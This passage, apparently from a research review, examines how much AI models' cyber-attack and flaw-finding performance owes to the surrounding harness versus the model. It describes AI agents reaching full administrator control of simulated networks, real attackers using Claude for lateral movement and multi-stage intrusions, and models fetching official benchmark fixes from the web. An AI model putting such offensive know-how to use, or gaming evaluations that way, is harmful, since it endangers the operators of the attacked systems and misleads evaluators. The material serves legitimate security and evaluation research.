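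Booz Allen again tested models without a harness for its October 2026 update, so the index doesn't show whether a harness would have the same effect on other models that the firm reports for Sonnet. The models had improved even without one. Claude Opus 5 took full control in every attempt, with or without a stolen login, and the highest intrusion score for a Chinese model rose from 47 to 70. GLM-5.3-Flash, which scored the 70, runs on users' own computers, where they can add any harness and the developer can't monitor them.

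### Cato Networks' laboratory attacks

*The Agentic Attacker* (Mittelman, Soprin and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which the security company Cato Networks connected OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to an agent platform, attack tools and written guidance, then directed it at a simulated company network. Some runs across the six scenarios failed, but the fastest successful run went from a single instruction to full administrator control in 40 minutes. CyberScoop's *Forget the model* adds that the agent began with an attacker's computer, the network's public address and a low-level employee's login, and had to discover the network's layout and a route through it.

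Mittelman and colleagues conclude that "the stack mattered more than the model", where the stack is everything that surrounded the model. Their experiment shows that the stack mattered, but not that it mattered more. They used only GPT-5.5 and a closely related version tuned for cybersecurity, and concentrated on GPT-5.5 in the later scenarios. Because the model hardly changed, most of the improvement had to come from something else. To compare the two, they would also have needed to run much weaker and much stronger models in the same harness. One of the researchers predicted to CyberScoop that other models would probably do about as well.

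The team says its runs went from failing to succeeding because of better guidance, context, tools and coordination. Some of this reflects the expertise of Cato's security specialists, who built the harness. A novice with GPT-5.5 could expect similar results only with a similar harness. The agent also mostly sped up known attack methods, and Mittelman and colleagues don't present the tests as evidence that it can discover new flaws. This fits the more modest reading of Booz Allen's claim, that a harness helps a model carry out a familiar kind of intrusion from start to finish.

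### What marks out the most dangerous attackers

Laboratory tests can't show whether real attackers build such harnesses. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They gave each attacker a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the attacker's profile, how much the model contributed, and the actual or possible damage.

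An attacker's technical skill correlated only weakly with the rest of the score (0.28, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one), as did the number of techniques the attacker used (0.27). The strongest marker of a high score was using Claude to move from machine to machine inside a victim's network. The 54 attackers who did this averaged 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole group.

About 80% of the attackers used Claude Code, which is a harness, but their risk scores were statistically indistinguishable from those of attackers who used only the chat window. General-purpose harnesses are now so common among attackers that using one is little indication of how dangerous an attacker is.

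Guru and colleagues nevertheless expect custom harnesses to distinguish the most dangerous attackers in future. Their main evidence is the group behind an espionage campaign that Anthropic disrupted in 2025. The group received the maximum score of 100 while using 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk attackers. Unlike them, it had connected Claude Code to existing security tools so that the model could carry out many stages of an attack by itself.

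This is a single case, and the harness isn't the only possible explanation for the score. The score counts damage, and the group had also broken into government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries. The data include only attackers whom Anthropic caught and whose activity it could describe in detail, so they would leave out an attacker who ran an open-weight model in a private harness.

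### Harnesses built automatically

Cato's harness took specialists to build, but AI systems can now do part of this work. O'Connor and Roccia cite *Synthesizing Multi-Agent Harnesses for Vulnerability Discovery* (April 2026), which describes AgentFlow, a system that builds harnesses. A mid-range open-weight model found ten previously unknown flaws in Google Chrome using a multi-agent harness that AgentFlow built for the task. Google confirmed two of the flaws as critical. According to *Automated Harness Synthesis* (2026), changing only the agents' roles, instructions, tools, communication and retries can alter a model's success rate several-fold.

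The Chrome result shows that a model doesn't have to be among the strongest to find new flaws. It doesn't contradict Booz Allen's test, because models in that test had to work from machine code without a harness, while most of Chrome's source code is public. But it does mean that weaker models' failure in that test can't be taken as a fixed limit. An elaborate harness designed for one purpose may achieve what simple supporting software does not.

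O'Connor and Roccia go further and conclude that the harness did "the heavy lifting". They give no figure for the same model in a simpler harness, or for a stronger model in the same one, so we can't tell how much the harness contributed. They also cite ExploitGym, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks, in which Mythos succeeded in 157 of 898 cases and GPT-5.5 in 120. They expect a little more engineering to close this gap. The same engineering might also help Mythos, but they had no access to Mythos to test this.

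*Reinforcement Building* (2026) describes how a system can automatically search for a better harness, in this case for agents that defend software. The model's weights stay fixed. The model first uses the current harness on a batch of known flaws, trying each one several times. Another agent, the optimiser, compares the attempts on each flaw to separate problems with the harness from bad luck in a single run. It looks for problems that recur across many flaws and proposes several alternative changes. The system tests the revised harnesses on a separate set of flaws before adopting one.

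The optimiser reads the developers' repairs for some of the training flaws, so it could cheat by writing the answers into the harness. To prevent this, a filter removes any change that names a file or function from those repairs. Without such a filter, a test on the same flaws would count answers supplied by the harness as the model's own discoveries. When a strong model improves a harness that a weaker model then uses, as happened at Cloudflare, the weaker model's combined score also includes some of the stronger model's work.

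*MetaVul* (2026) searches for harnesses that detect flaws in code and keeps its final test examples away from the agents that run the search. It then tests the best harnesses with both the original model and a second one. A harness that works with only one model needs adapting for each new release, but sharing one that works with many can make them all more capable at once, including models that evaluators have already tested alone and judged safe.

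## How much of a benchmark score belongs to the harness

Booz Allen's result for Sonnet and the Chrome flaws each come from one model in one specialised harness, so they can't show how much harnesses matter in general. To measure that, many researchers in 2026 ran several models in several harnesses on the same tasks, mostly in software repair, science and medicine rather than hacking. One team found almost eight times as much variance between harnesses as between models, while another found that model effects spanned five times the range of harness effects. Much of this disagreement comes from which models and harnesses the researchers chose.

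### Splitting up the variation

Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, describe the average score of model m in harness h on run r as a sum:

score = μ + α_m + β_h + γ_mh + ε_mhr

μ is the average of all the scores, α_m is how far the model's average lies above or below μ, and β_h is how far the harness's average does. The interaction γ_mh is how much better or worse the pair scores on average than μ + α_m + β_h, and ε_mhr is how far a single run's score is from the pair's average. This extends the two-by-two interaction to any number of models and harnesses. The effects are now measured from an average because there is no run without a model to use as a baseline.

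Suppose three models each run twice in two harnesses, with these invented scores:

| | Harness X | Harness Y | Model's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 53, 57 | 65, 69 | 61 |
| Model B | 55, 59 | 59, 63 | 59 |
| Model C | 24, 28 | 32, 36 | 30 |
| Harness's average | 46 | 54 | 50 |

Model A's score of 69 splits into 50 + 11 + 4 + 2 + 2. The overall average is 50. The model averages 11 points above that and the harness 4 points above, which together would give a score of 65. The pair averages 67, so the interaction between model and harness adds 2 points. This run scored 2 points above the pair's average.

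Each part's share is the sum of its squared values across all runs, divided by the total for all four parts. The model accounts for 90% of the variation in scores, the harness for 7%, the interaction between them for 1% and run-to-run noise for 2%. These are shares of the differences between scores, so they don't mean that 90% of the 69 points belongs to the model, which couldn't have attempted the task without some harness.

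Without Model C, the same calculation gives 4% for the model, 64% for the harness, 16% for the interaction and 16% for noise, even though the remaining scores are unchanged. Most of the original variation came from Model C being so weak. The interaction also matters more than it appeared to when its share was 1%, because Model A beats Model B in harness Y and loses to it in harness X.

### Balanced tests and public leaderboards

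Wang and colleagues ran every combination of five open-weight models and five harnesses three times on 107 medical tasks. Averaged over four kinds of task, the model accounted for 58% of the variation in results, the harness for 12%, the interaction between the two for 12%, and run-to-run noise for 18%. When the task was to find facts in long patient histories, the harness and the interaction together accounted for 40%. On multi-step work with clinical data, where the models rarely succeeded, noise accounted for 40% and the model for 36%.

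On the history tasks and a set of clinical calculations, the harnesses differed mainly in how often the agent gave an answer. For the same model, the share of attempts with an answer varied by as much as 54 percentage points between harnesses. On questions that every harness answered, scores usually differed by only 2 to 6 points.

The researchers also built a harness whose features they could switch off one at a time, to see where an interaction between model and harness can come from. Without a running plan, GPT-OSS-120B stopped much earlier, which cut its success rate on browser tasks from 18% to about zero, but Qwen3.6-35B-A3B stayed at 44% with or without the plan.

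Public leaderboards cover many more models and harnesses, but most model-harness combinations are missing. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 134 entries for SWE-bench Verified. Scores for the same model in different harnesses had a median range of 15.6 points, compared with 12.0 points for different models in the same harness. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored from 33.6% to 63.4% across nine harnesses, while the top thirty entries were all within 8.8 points of one another.

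These medians don't show that the harness matters more than the model. A range tends to grow with the number of entries, and the entries covered only 55 of the 1,020 possible combinations of model and harness. Even repeat entries of the same model in the same harness differed by a median of 5.4 points, partly because teams had revised the harness in between. Using only the part of the leaderboard where models and harnesses overlapped, Liu and colleagues estimated effects that spanned 48 points for models and 38 for harnesses.

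The missing combinations also distort estimates of variance. *Model or Scaffold?* (Bulut, 2026) analysed a later version of the same leaderboard and at first attributed 53% of the variation in ability to the model, 38% to the harness and 9% to the particular pairing of the two. But 93 of the 111 models appeared in only one harness. When one of those models scores well, the data can't show whether the model or the harness is responsible, so the split depends mostly on the statistical assumptions.

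Bulut therefore repeated the analysis on the 35 runs where every model appeared in at least two harnesses and every harness with at least two models. The model's share rose to 81%, with 14% for the harness and 5% for the pair. The plausible ranges are wide, from 54% to 93% for the model and from 2% to 39% for the harness. But 143 runs of Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, gave similar shares of 88%, 8% and 4%. Bulut's figure for the pair includes run-to-run noise, which Wang and colleagues measured separately.

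Some of the largest gaps come from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a Princeton project that runs the same models in more than one harness. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) quotes its results for 50 software repairs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in a harness called SWE-Agent and 34% in the leaderboard's own general-purpose harness. GPT-5 scored 46% and 12%, and o4-mini's two scores were nearly 48 points apart. SWE-Agent is designed for this kind of repair, so these gaps show how much better the models score in a specialised harness than in a general one. Scores from two good coding harnesses would probably be much closer.

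### When the better harness depends on the model

Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *SciWorkBench*, ran four models on 98 tasks from biology, chemistry, materials science and physics. Each model worked in both Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's harness:

| Model | Claude Code | Codex | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 47.0 | 32.9 | +14.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 47.4 | 40.8 | +6.6 |
| Seed2.1 Pro | 32.0 | 37.6 | −5.6 |
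| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 22.1 | 37.6 | −15.5 |

The four models average almost the same score in Claude Code (37.1) and Codex (37.2), but their ranking differs. GLM-5.3-Flash leads Gemini 3.5 Flash by 25 points in Claude Code and trails it by 5 in Codex. Applying the equation to the eight scores attributes 47% of the variation to the model, almost none to the harness, and 53% to noise and the interaction between model and harness. The eight scores alone aren't enough to separate the interaction from the noise.

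The same pattern appears outside *SciWorkBench*. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 53% on the SWE-bench leaderboard in a harness entered by EPAM, a software company. That was the model's best result among the overlapping entries that Bulut analysed, but GPT-4o scored only 26% in the same harness, compared with 38% to 39% in two others. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) reports a weaker version of the pattern for banking rules. Averaged over four models, the share of cases handled correctly varied only from 87.3% to 92.1% across five harnesses. But one Qwen model was the most compliant of the four when a reviewer checked its work (93.6%) and the least compliant when it had to search for the bank's policy (82.1%). The test for an interaction between model and harness gave a p-value of 0.07, which is suggestive but not conclusive.

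Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, estimated how well two harnesses would agree about which models are better, using almost 30,000 attempts from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. With a very large number of tasks, their measure becomes

agreement = model variance / (model variance + interaction variance).

This measure leaves out the harness's average effect, because raising every model's score by the same amount doesn't change their order. Agreement ranged from 0.15 on Online-Mind2Web, where agents run errands on live websites, to 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard, where they reproduce the results of scientific papers. These estimates are rough because each benchmark had only two or three harnesses. The true value for Online-Mind2Web could plausibly be between almost zero and 0.58.

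Adding tasks does little to fix low agreement between harnesses. It reduces the luck in which tasks a model gets, but how well the model suits the harness still affects its score on every new task. Hardy and colleagues calculate that even an unlimited number of tasks would raise the reliability of the model ranking on Online-Mind2Web only from 0.148 to 0.153. Agreement can also be low because the models are about equally good, which leaves little difference between them for a second harness to reproduce.

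### Why the studies disagree

Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence that the model matters more than the harness, in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*. They ran eight models on 6,627 tasks from 54 benchmarks, three times in Terminus-2, a harness used for all the models, and three times in the model developer's own harness. After adjusting for benchmark difficulty, they found that model effects spanned about 45 points and harness effects about 9, a ratio of 5.2.

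Zhang, Xu and colleagues got the opposite result from three models, three harnesses and 100 software repairs. The variance between harnesses was 7.8 times the variance between models. Variance is measured in squared units, so the number to compare with the 5.2 from Shi and colleagues is the square root of 7.8, about 2.8. Scores typically spread 2.8 times as far between harnesses as between models, a less lopsided result than Shi and colleagues found.

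The choice of models explains much of the difference. Shi and colleagues included models as far apart as GPT-5-nano, one of OpenAI's smallest, and Claude Opus 4.6. Zhang, Xu and colleagues deliberately picked three models that were close together on a coding leaderboard, which is like leaving Model C out of the invented example. They also chose very different harnesses, ranging from one with no retries or checks to one that checked each step and could return to an earlier state. Shi and colleagues compared complete harnesses and didn't include a deliberately bare one.

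Both designs answer a reasonable question. Someone choosing between the leading models needs to know what matters when models are nearly equal, while testing whether a small model can catch up with a large one requires the full range of models. Across that range, the evidence suggests that the model matters more than the harness. But Shi and colleagues ran each developer's harness only with that developer's models, so they couldn't have found a case like Gemini in Claude Code, where one company's harness works badly with another company's model.

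The results of studies that change one part at a time depend just as much on which models and harnesses they compare. In *DeltaScience* (2026), a better harness raised the score of the model HY4 by 11.0 points, about twice the difference between HY4 and the models it was compared with, one of which was a smaller version of HY4. On Agents' Last Exam, another benchmark, scores spanned 4.9 points across five harnesses with the same model, and 16.8 points across twelve models with the same harness.

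Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, argue that many reported harness effects could be luck, since most studies run each combination of model and harness only once or twice. In a test they cite, ten identical runs on SWE-bench Verified differed by up to 6 points. The ranking reversals that Zhang, Xu and colleagues report could also be luck. They count six reversals in nine comparisons, but three of those reversals depend on a gap of half a point, which is one success in 200 attempts.

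Liu and Han ran seven models in three popular harnesses and repeated many of the runs unchanged. On the 45 hardest tasks, switching harnesses changed the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks, the same as rerunning the same harness. On a larger set, eight of the twelve comparisons between harnesses ruled out a true gap of more than 5 points. All three harnesses were mature, so the result is consistent with the much larger gaps between specialised and general harnesses.

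A harness called OpenCode was an exception. With one Qwen model, it scored 8 to 9 points below the others, apparently because it didn't continue responses that had reached the length limit. With one DeepSeek model on the hardest tasks, it scored 14 points above the simplest harness. Anyone who had tested OpenCode with only one of these models would have drawn the wrong conclusion about how well it worked with the other.

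A harness can also score well or badly for reasons unrelated to the model's ability. Liu and Han had to discard their early runs because the DeepSeek and Qwen models had web access and downloaded the official repair in 71% of attempts. In another study they describe, one harness's score rose from 19.1% to 73.4% when the researchers connected it to the benchmark properly.

Dividing credit for a score between the model and the harness is even harder when they are tuned to work together. Teams on a leaderboard choose a model and adapt their harness to it, so an entry's score partly reflects their engineering effort. Developers can also train a model on records of work in a particular harness. Liu and Han cite a study in which models trained this way lost up to 29 points when they moved to a different harness. Their low score there would reflect their unfamiliarity with the new harness as well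 as any fault in its design.

In extreme cases, the harness can account for almost all of the score. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026) examined a test in which agents collect trade records from an unreliable source. The harness fetched the pages, retried after errors, removed duplicates and submitted the result. Kimi and Claude both scored 97.5, and a script with no model scored 96.8. The grader also checked only the form of the submission, so it gave invented records the same score as real ones. When the researchers left the decisions to the model and checked the records themselves, the scores of eight models ranged from 0 to 0.974 out of 1. The harness was an existing tool, and testing it without a model was enough to expose the problem.

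### Do harnesses matter less as models improve?

A more capable model might manage its own work and need less help from the harness. Published SWE-bench scores collected by Guo and colleagues seem to support this. GPT-4o scored from 23.2% to 38.8% depending on the harness, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 33.6% to 53.6%. Claude Opus 4 and 4.5, taken together, ranged only from 73.2% to 77.6%.

High scores leave less room for improvement, but that explains only part of the narrowing. Moving from the worst harness to the best multiplied the odds of success by about 2.1 for GPT-4o, 2.3 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 1.3 for the Opus models. The harnesses may also have become more alike, with fewer poor ones still in use when the Opus models appeared. Opus 4.5 still gained a lot from a change of harness on a harder test, SWE-Bench Pro, scoring 45.9% in a standard harness and 55.4% in Claude Code, according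 to the figures that Zhang, Xu and colleagues quote.

Later studies that tested for a trend have found no steady decline in the harness's effect as models get stronger. *Beyond the Model* (2026) reports that OpenCode's advantage over a minimal harness shrank from about 6 points with Qwen3-Max to 2.7 with the stronger Qwen3.7-Max, but the advantage didn't shrink steadily in every model family. The paper suggests that very weak models can't use a complex harness, while strong ones can solve many of the tasks without it. *It's Not the Capability* (2026) also rejects a simple downward trend, based on 432 runs. The leading chat model it tested did best with a light harness, and the leading reasoning model did best with a strict one.

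The choice of measure can create an apparent trend. *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (2026) compares five harnesses on small models of four sizes. From the smallest model to the largest, the gap between the best and worst harness was 65, 60, 79 and 78 points, so it didn't shrink overall. But the leading harness's advantage over one other harness fell from 49 points to 8, because that one did much better with larger models. Someone who compared only those two would conclude that the choice of harness matters less as models get larger.

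Among the newest models, the harness's effect on the score seems to depend on how hard the test is. Liu and Han found that Claude Opus 5.5 solved between 36 and 38 of the 45 hardest SWE-bench tasks in all three harnesses, and between 93% and 95% of the other tasks. But when Shi and colleagues ran nine models on 82 very difficult tasks from many fields, GPT-5.5's score rose from 19.5% in Terminus-2 to 28.0% in Codex. The next two models gained 4.8 and 2.4 points from their own developers' harnesses. None of the six weaker models gained more than 1.2 points from Claude Code, and three scored lower with it.

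The three strongest models had harnesses made for them, and most of the others did not. The three models' gains were also only seven, four and two tasks. Even so, the two results are compatible. A harness can add little when a model almost always succeeds, or when it almost always fails because the tasks are too hard for it. It can help most between these extremes, and as models improve, harder tasks fall into that range. A gap that has closed on an old benchmark can therefore reappear on a new one, and models have usually only begun to manage the tasks that matter for danger thresholds.

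### What a ranking from one harness supports

A ranking from one harness is good evidence of how those models compare in that harness. Hardy and colleagues estimated the reliability of ranking fixed combinations of model and harness at 0.94 to 0.99 across their nine benchmarks. The reliability of ranking models regardless of harness ranged from 0.15 to 0.84.

Whether a ranking holds in another harness depends on the size of the lead. Bulut predicted a model's score in a harness from how the model and the harness had each done in other combinations, and was off by about 7 points on average. In 15 cases where two models had both run in the same two harnesses, the order changed in only two, and the gaps in both were small. A lead of a few points on a coding benchmark is therefore weak evidence of which model will do better in another harness, while a lead of 30 will usually hold. But no margin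 is safe in every field, since GLM-5.3-Flash lost a 25-point lead over Gemini 3.5 Flash when both moved to Codex.

Scores carry over between harnesses less well than the ranking of models does, and this matters most when a score is close to a danger threshold. Shi and colleagues give the strongest evidence for the importance of the model, but even in their data the harness effects spanned 9 points. The Cyber Weapon Index ranks models without a harness, although most of the attackers that Guru and colleagues studied used one.

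## Language models combined with fuzzers and static analysers

Fuzzers and static analysers, unlike a harness, were finding flaws before language models existed, so any test that combines them with a model needs a baseline of what the tools find without it.

### What the tools find and miss

A fuzzer repeatedly runs a program on altered copies of earlier inputs. When an input makes the program run code that no earlier input reached, the fuzzer keeps that input and alters it further. A small program called a test driver passes each input to the part of the software being tested. Extra checks called sanitizers stop the program when it does something unsafe, such as writing past the end of a block of memory. Each crash comes with the input that caused it, so anyone can confirm the fault by rerunning that input.

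The fuzzer has no information about the program's purpose, so it has trouble reaching code that runs only under precise conditions. Suppose a program rejects any file that doesn't start with a particular four-byte sequence, and compares all four bytes at once. A random guess has a one in 4.3 billion chance of matching, and a near miss reaches no new code, so the fuzzer can't detect that it was close.

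Sheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *FuzzingBrain V2*, describe a flaw that appears only when a program reads a time ending in 60 seconds, which happens when clocks add a leap second. The program accepts such a time only if it is one of certain past leap seconds. An AI agent found the flaw by trying historical leap seconds until one worked. A fuzzer would have to produce an accepted time by chance, in the right format.

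Fuzzers also miss faults that don't cause a crash. And if a shallow fault keeps stopping the program, the fuzzer may never reach a deeper one.

A static analyser compares code with rules that describe known kinds of fault. It can examine code that no test input reaches, but it often can't tell whether an attacker could reach that code or whether a check elsewhere makes it safe. It therefore raises many false alarms and provides no crashing input to help a reviewer sort them. It also misses faults that its rules don't describe. In *Antares* (2026), small models trained to locate flaws did better than both static analysers and open models hundreds of times their size. But every system had difficulty with projects from Maven, a collection of Java software, so combining systems would probably help less there.

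### Where a model fits in

Most of the evidence on combining these tools with models comes from the AI Cyber Challenge, which the US defence research agency DARPA ran from 2023 to 2025. Seven of the 42 entrants reached the final, where their systems had about 143 hours to find and repair flaws in real open-source software without human help. The organisers had added 63 flaws, most of them artificial. Each team could spend $85,000 on computing and $50,000 on language models. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the finalists' code, logs and results. Several of the reviewers had competed in the challenge.

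Six of the seven teams had a model write starting inputs for their fuzzers. The model read the test driver, worked out what kind of input the driver takes, and wrote a Python script to produce some. Four teams also asked the model for new inputs when the fuzzer got stuck at a condition. The model supplies an input that meets a condition random changes almost never satisfy, and the fuzzer then tries huge numbers of variations on that input to test the code beyond the condition.

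Five teams used models together with static analysers to choose targets. *ATLANTIS* (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes how the winning system did this. A model listed suspected flaws and the lines of code that lead to them, and the fuzzer gave higher scores to inputs that ran those lines. Because the model could be wrong, the fuzzer chose only half of its inputs by score. It chose a quarter from all inputs that had reached at least one listed line, and the last quarter completely at random.

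Models can also help judge which of a static analyser's warnings are real. The organisers sent the teams 13 reports in the format static analysers use, and eight of them described real flaws. Three teams relied mainly on a model's judgement. One classified ten reports correctly and another nine. The third team's system broke down early in the final and scored no points for this task. A team that accepted every report would have got eight right, so the models in the two working systems added only one or two correct answers on this small set.

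Filtering worked better in the system that Sheng and colleagues built after the competition. One model flagged about a thousand suspicious places in the code, and another selected 96 of them for further work. These covered 35 of the 36 flaws the system eventually confirmed. The system found the remaining flaw because it also gave the fuzzer starting inputs based on places the second model had rejected. Without the filter, it found only 30 flaws because it ran out of time checking false leads.

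The last job is to confirm a fault. The model writes an input that should trigger it, and the system runs the program on that input. A crash is strong evidence of a fault, so the system can tolerate many failed attempts. Five finalists also passed their models' inputs to a fuzzer, which could alter inputs that had nearly worked until they caused a crash. Three also used the fuzzer's data on reachable code to guide the model.

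The winning team ran different fuzzers side by side and shared useful inputs among them. Zhang, Park and colleagues connect this approach to EnFuzz (2019), an earlier system that synchronised inputs among diverse fuzzers. Sharing lets one fuzzer continue from a point that another reached but couldn't get past, so the group can find flaws that no fuzzer would find alone.

### What the finalists added to plain fuzzing

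After the competition, Zhang, Park and colleagues ran ordinary fuzzers on the same flaws without a language model:

| Language | Flaws | Found by plain fuzzing | Further flaws found by finalists | Found by neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 40 | 30 | 8 | 2 |
| Java | 23 | 4 | 14 | 5 |
| Total | 63 | 34 | 22 | 7 |

Plain fuzzing found more than half of the flaws, so most of a finalist's score could have come from the fuzzer. The test favoured plain fuzzing in some ways. The researchers ran only the test drivers that could reach a flaw, gave each one 16 processor cores for up to six hours, and counted a flaw if any of three runs found it. The finalists had to divide their effort among 301 test drivers without knowing which ones could reach a flaw. But a longer run or a different fuzzer might have found more.

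The teams together found the 22 further flaws, and six of the systems each found between 7 and 16 of them. Some of the flaws required a valid spreadsheet or a PDF containing a form, and others required input that would survive decompression or a change of encoding. Fifteen of the 22 were in challenges where the systems received a list of recent code changes and had to find the flaw those changes introduced, so the combination did best when such a list had already narrowed the search.

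Zhang, Park and colleagues credit most of this gain to the models, because few teams had improved their fuzzers in other ways. But they didn't test the systems without the models, and the results of one team, 42-b3yond-6ug, make this explanation less certain. Its system relied on fuzzing and conventional program analysis, and used models only for supporting jobs such as writing starting inputs. The team spent $1,100 on models, while the winner spent $29,400. Yet by Kim and colleagues' count, it found 41 of the 70 flaws and the winner found 43.

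The other team found almost as many flaws as the winner without using models heavily. This doesn't mean that the winner wasted the other $28,300, because some of it paid for repairs, which earned more points than finding flaws, and the winner's system didn't work at all on one group of Java challenges. The other team came sixth overall, largely because an error in its software stopped it from submitting most of its repairs.

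Similar failures affected many of the scores. Preparing the network program Wireshark for testing took about a terabyte of disk space, which probably disabled the systems that came second and third. Another system ran out of memory and never recovered. Zhang, Park and colleagues estimate that a system that reliably ran plain fuzzing and a simple repair agent would have finished in the top three.

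### Why credit doesn't measure contribution

The winning team published its own account of which parts found what. Its system, Atlantis, produced 118 crashing inputs that passed the competition's checks, though some later turned out to be duplicates or failed a manual review. The main bug-finding engine produced 84 of them:

| Part of the engine | Use of models during the run | Confirmed findings | Share of all 118 |
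|---|---|---|---|
| Supplied fuzzer | None | 58 | 49.2% |
| Supplied starting inputs | None | 9 | 7.6% |
| Fuzzer that also solves for conditions in the code | None | 2 | 1.7% |
| Lists of useful words and values | Low | 0 | 0.0% |
| Inputs built from a description of the format | Medium | 8 | 6.8% |
| Agents that look for flaws and write attacks | High | 7 | 5.9% |

The supplied fuzzer and inputs account for 56.8% of the findings, and the part that used models most accounts for 5.9%. These shares don't show how well Atlantis would have done without its most expensive models, because the table counts each finding only under the part that produced the final crashing input. If a model wrote an input that got past a difficult check and the fuzzer then changed one byte and caused a crash, the finding was counted under the fuzzer. Kim and colleagues warn about this, and say that every part helped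 the system reach more code.

The shares can also overstate a part's contribution. If two parts would both have found the same flaw, the faster one gets the credit, even though the system would still have found the flaw without it.

Sheng and colleagues tested their new system on the competition's 40 C flaws, and it found 36. The system has two fuzzers. One searches broadly in the background, while the other targets code that the models flag as suspicious. The background fuzzer got credit for 21 of the 36 finds and the model-guided fuzzer for 15. The system still found 35 flaws when the researchers removed the background fuzzer, but only 19 when they removed the model-guided fuzzer instead.

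The background fuzzer had mostly found easy flaws first, some of them within seconds. Without it, the system took twice as long on challenges that came with a list of code changes, but the model-guided fuzzer eventually found nearly everything. Someone who used the credits to decide which part to keep would have chosen the wrong one. Even the 19 isn't a result for fuzzing alone, because a model still wrote starting inputs for the background fuzzer.

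The models also needed the tools. When the researchers removed the tools that show which code an input reaches, the total fell from 36 to 28, and the number of especially hard flaws fell from nine to one. In the leap-second case, the agent made no progress until these tools showed that its inputs weren't reaching the faulty function. The exact numbers could change if the experiment were repeated, since the system without its filter found one flaw that the full system missed.

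Nobody has published a similar removal test for Atlantis. Chin, Kim and colleagues (2026) explain in *OSS-CRS* that each finalist built its system as a single block, so researchers couldn't combine a fuzzer from one with a repair agent from another. The team built a shared platform to make such tests possible and moved Atlantis onto it. Atlantis found ten previously unknown bugs in eight open-source projects on that platform, but this result is also for the whole system.

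### How much the later system gained

Sheng and colleagues' system found 36 of the 40 flaws, compared with 29 for the original Atlantis and 26 for Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.5, but the conditions differed. Sheng and colleagues told their own system and Claude Code which test driver and sanitizer to use, while Atlantis had to work this out during the competition. Their system and Claude Code also used newer models than Atlantis did. Claude Code had up to two hours of human guidance on each challenge, so its score doesn't show how many flaws it would find alone.

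Plain fuzzing is the most informative baseline, but neither comparison uses it. In the tests by Zhang, Park and colleagues, it found 30 of the same 40 flaws, more than either Atlantis or Claude Code. The new system found six more than plain fuzzing, which is only a rough estimate of what the models added because the amounts of computing were different. The new system took an average of 12 to 18 minutes per flaw found, depending on the type of challenge.

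The totals also don't show whether a system found the flaws that others miss. Sheng and colleagues classed 12 flaws as hard to find because they lay deep in the code, were masked by other faults or needed several inputs in sequence. The new system found nine of these, all with the model-guided fuzzer, while Atlantis had found five.

### When models handle tool evidence badly

A tool's report can lead a model to repair the wrong part of a program. Zhang, Park and colleagues gave two coding agents the crashing input and crash report for each of the competition's flaws and asked for a repair. Many of the repairs passed every automatic test, but human experts rejected 38% of those from Claude Code and 46% of those from a simpler agent. One common mistake was repairing the code where the program crashed when the cause was elsewhere. When a program ran forever, the agents often limited the number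 of repetitions without fixing the original error.

In one case, the crash reports were misleading. The build process for Mongoose, a networking library, merges many source files into one, but the reports listed the original files. The agents repaired those files and missed the merged one. They had no reason to distrust the reports, and the automatic tests didn't catch the mistake.

The two highest-scoring finalists did better. Experts rejected 16% and 21% of their repairs, which is still a high error rate for repairs that had already passed a set of checks. The more accurate systems tended to test each repair against several crashing inputs, run a fuzzer on the repaired program, or have a model review earlier failures.

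A system can also connect sound evidence to the wrong claim. Atlantis accepted a report only if it matched a crash the system had already produced, which should have been safer than trusting a model's opinion. It still matched real crashes to two of the five false reports.

Models sometimes make too little use of a tool's output. *Antaeus* (2026) tested systems on 35 logic flaws in programs. Its harness ranks a program's functions, supplies context from the rest of the code and makes the model examine every function on the list. With Claude Opus 4.7, the harness found 20 flaws, while the best competing method found 13. The study also gave the same ranking to coding agents that could decide when to stop. These agents looked at more functions but still gave up early, and they raised more false alarms without reaching the faulty functions.

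### Could smaller models have found Mythos's flaws?

A dispute over Claude Mythos Preview raises the same problem of separating the model from its support. When Anthropic announced the model in April 2026, it reported that Mythos had found thousands of unknown flaws, including one that had been in the OpenBSD operating system for 27 years. Critics replied that much weaker models could have found these flaws with the right support.

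Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviews the public evidence and separates finding a flaw from exploiting it. Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend on about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test exploitation. The evidence on finding flaws is less clear. Twenty-one organisations recorded 262% more serious flaws in May 2026 than their 2025 baseline, but Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for the search. Older models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had spent as much on running them.

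Epoch AI also considers curl, a widely used program for transferring data that several AI tools had already examined. Mythos found one minor flaw there and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI takes this as a sign that earlier tools had already found what Mythos could find. But Stanislav Fort writes in *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE* that the curl project has since confirmed 12 more flaws. Unless those flaws are in new code, both Mythos and the earlier tools missed them.

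Fort made the original claim about weaker models and founded AISLE, which sells an AI system for finding flaws. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort showed eight small or cheap models the faulty function behind Mythos's best-known find, a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system. All eight identified the flaw, including one that uses only 3.6 billion parameters at a time. Fort concluded that the advantage lies in the system around the model.

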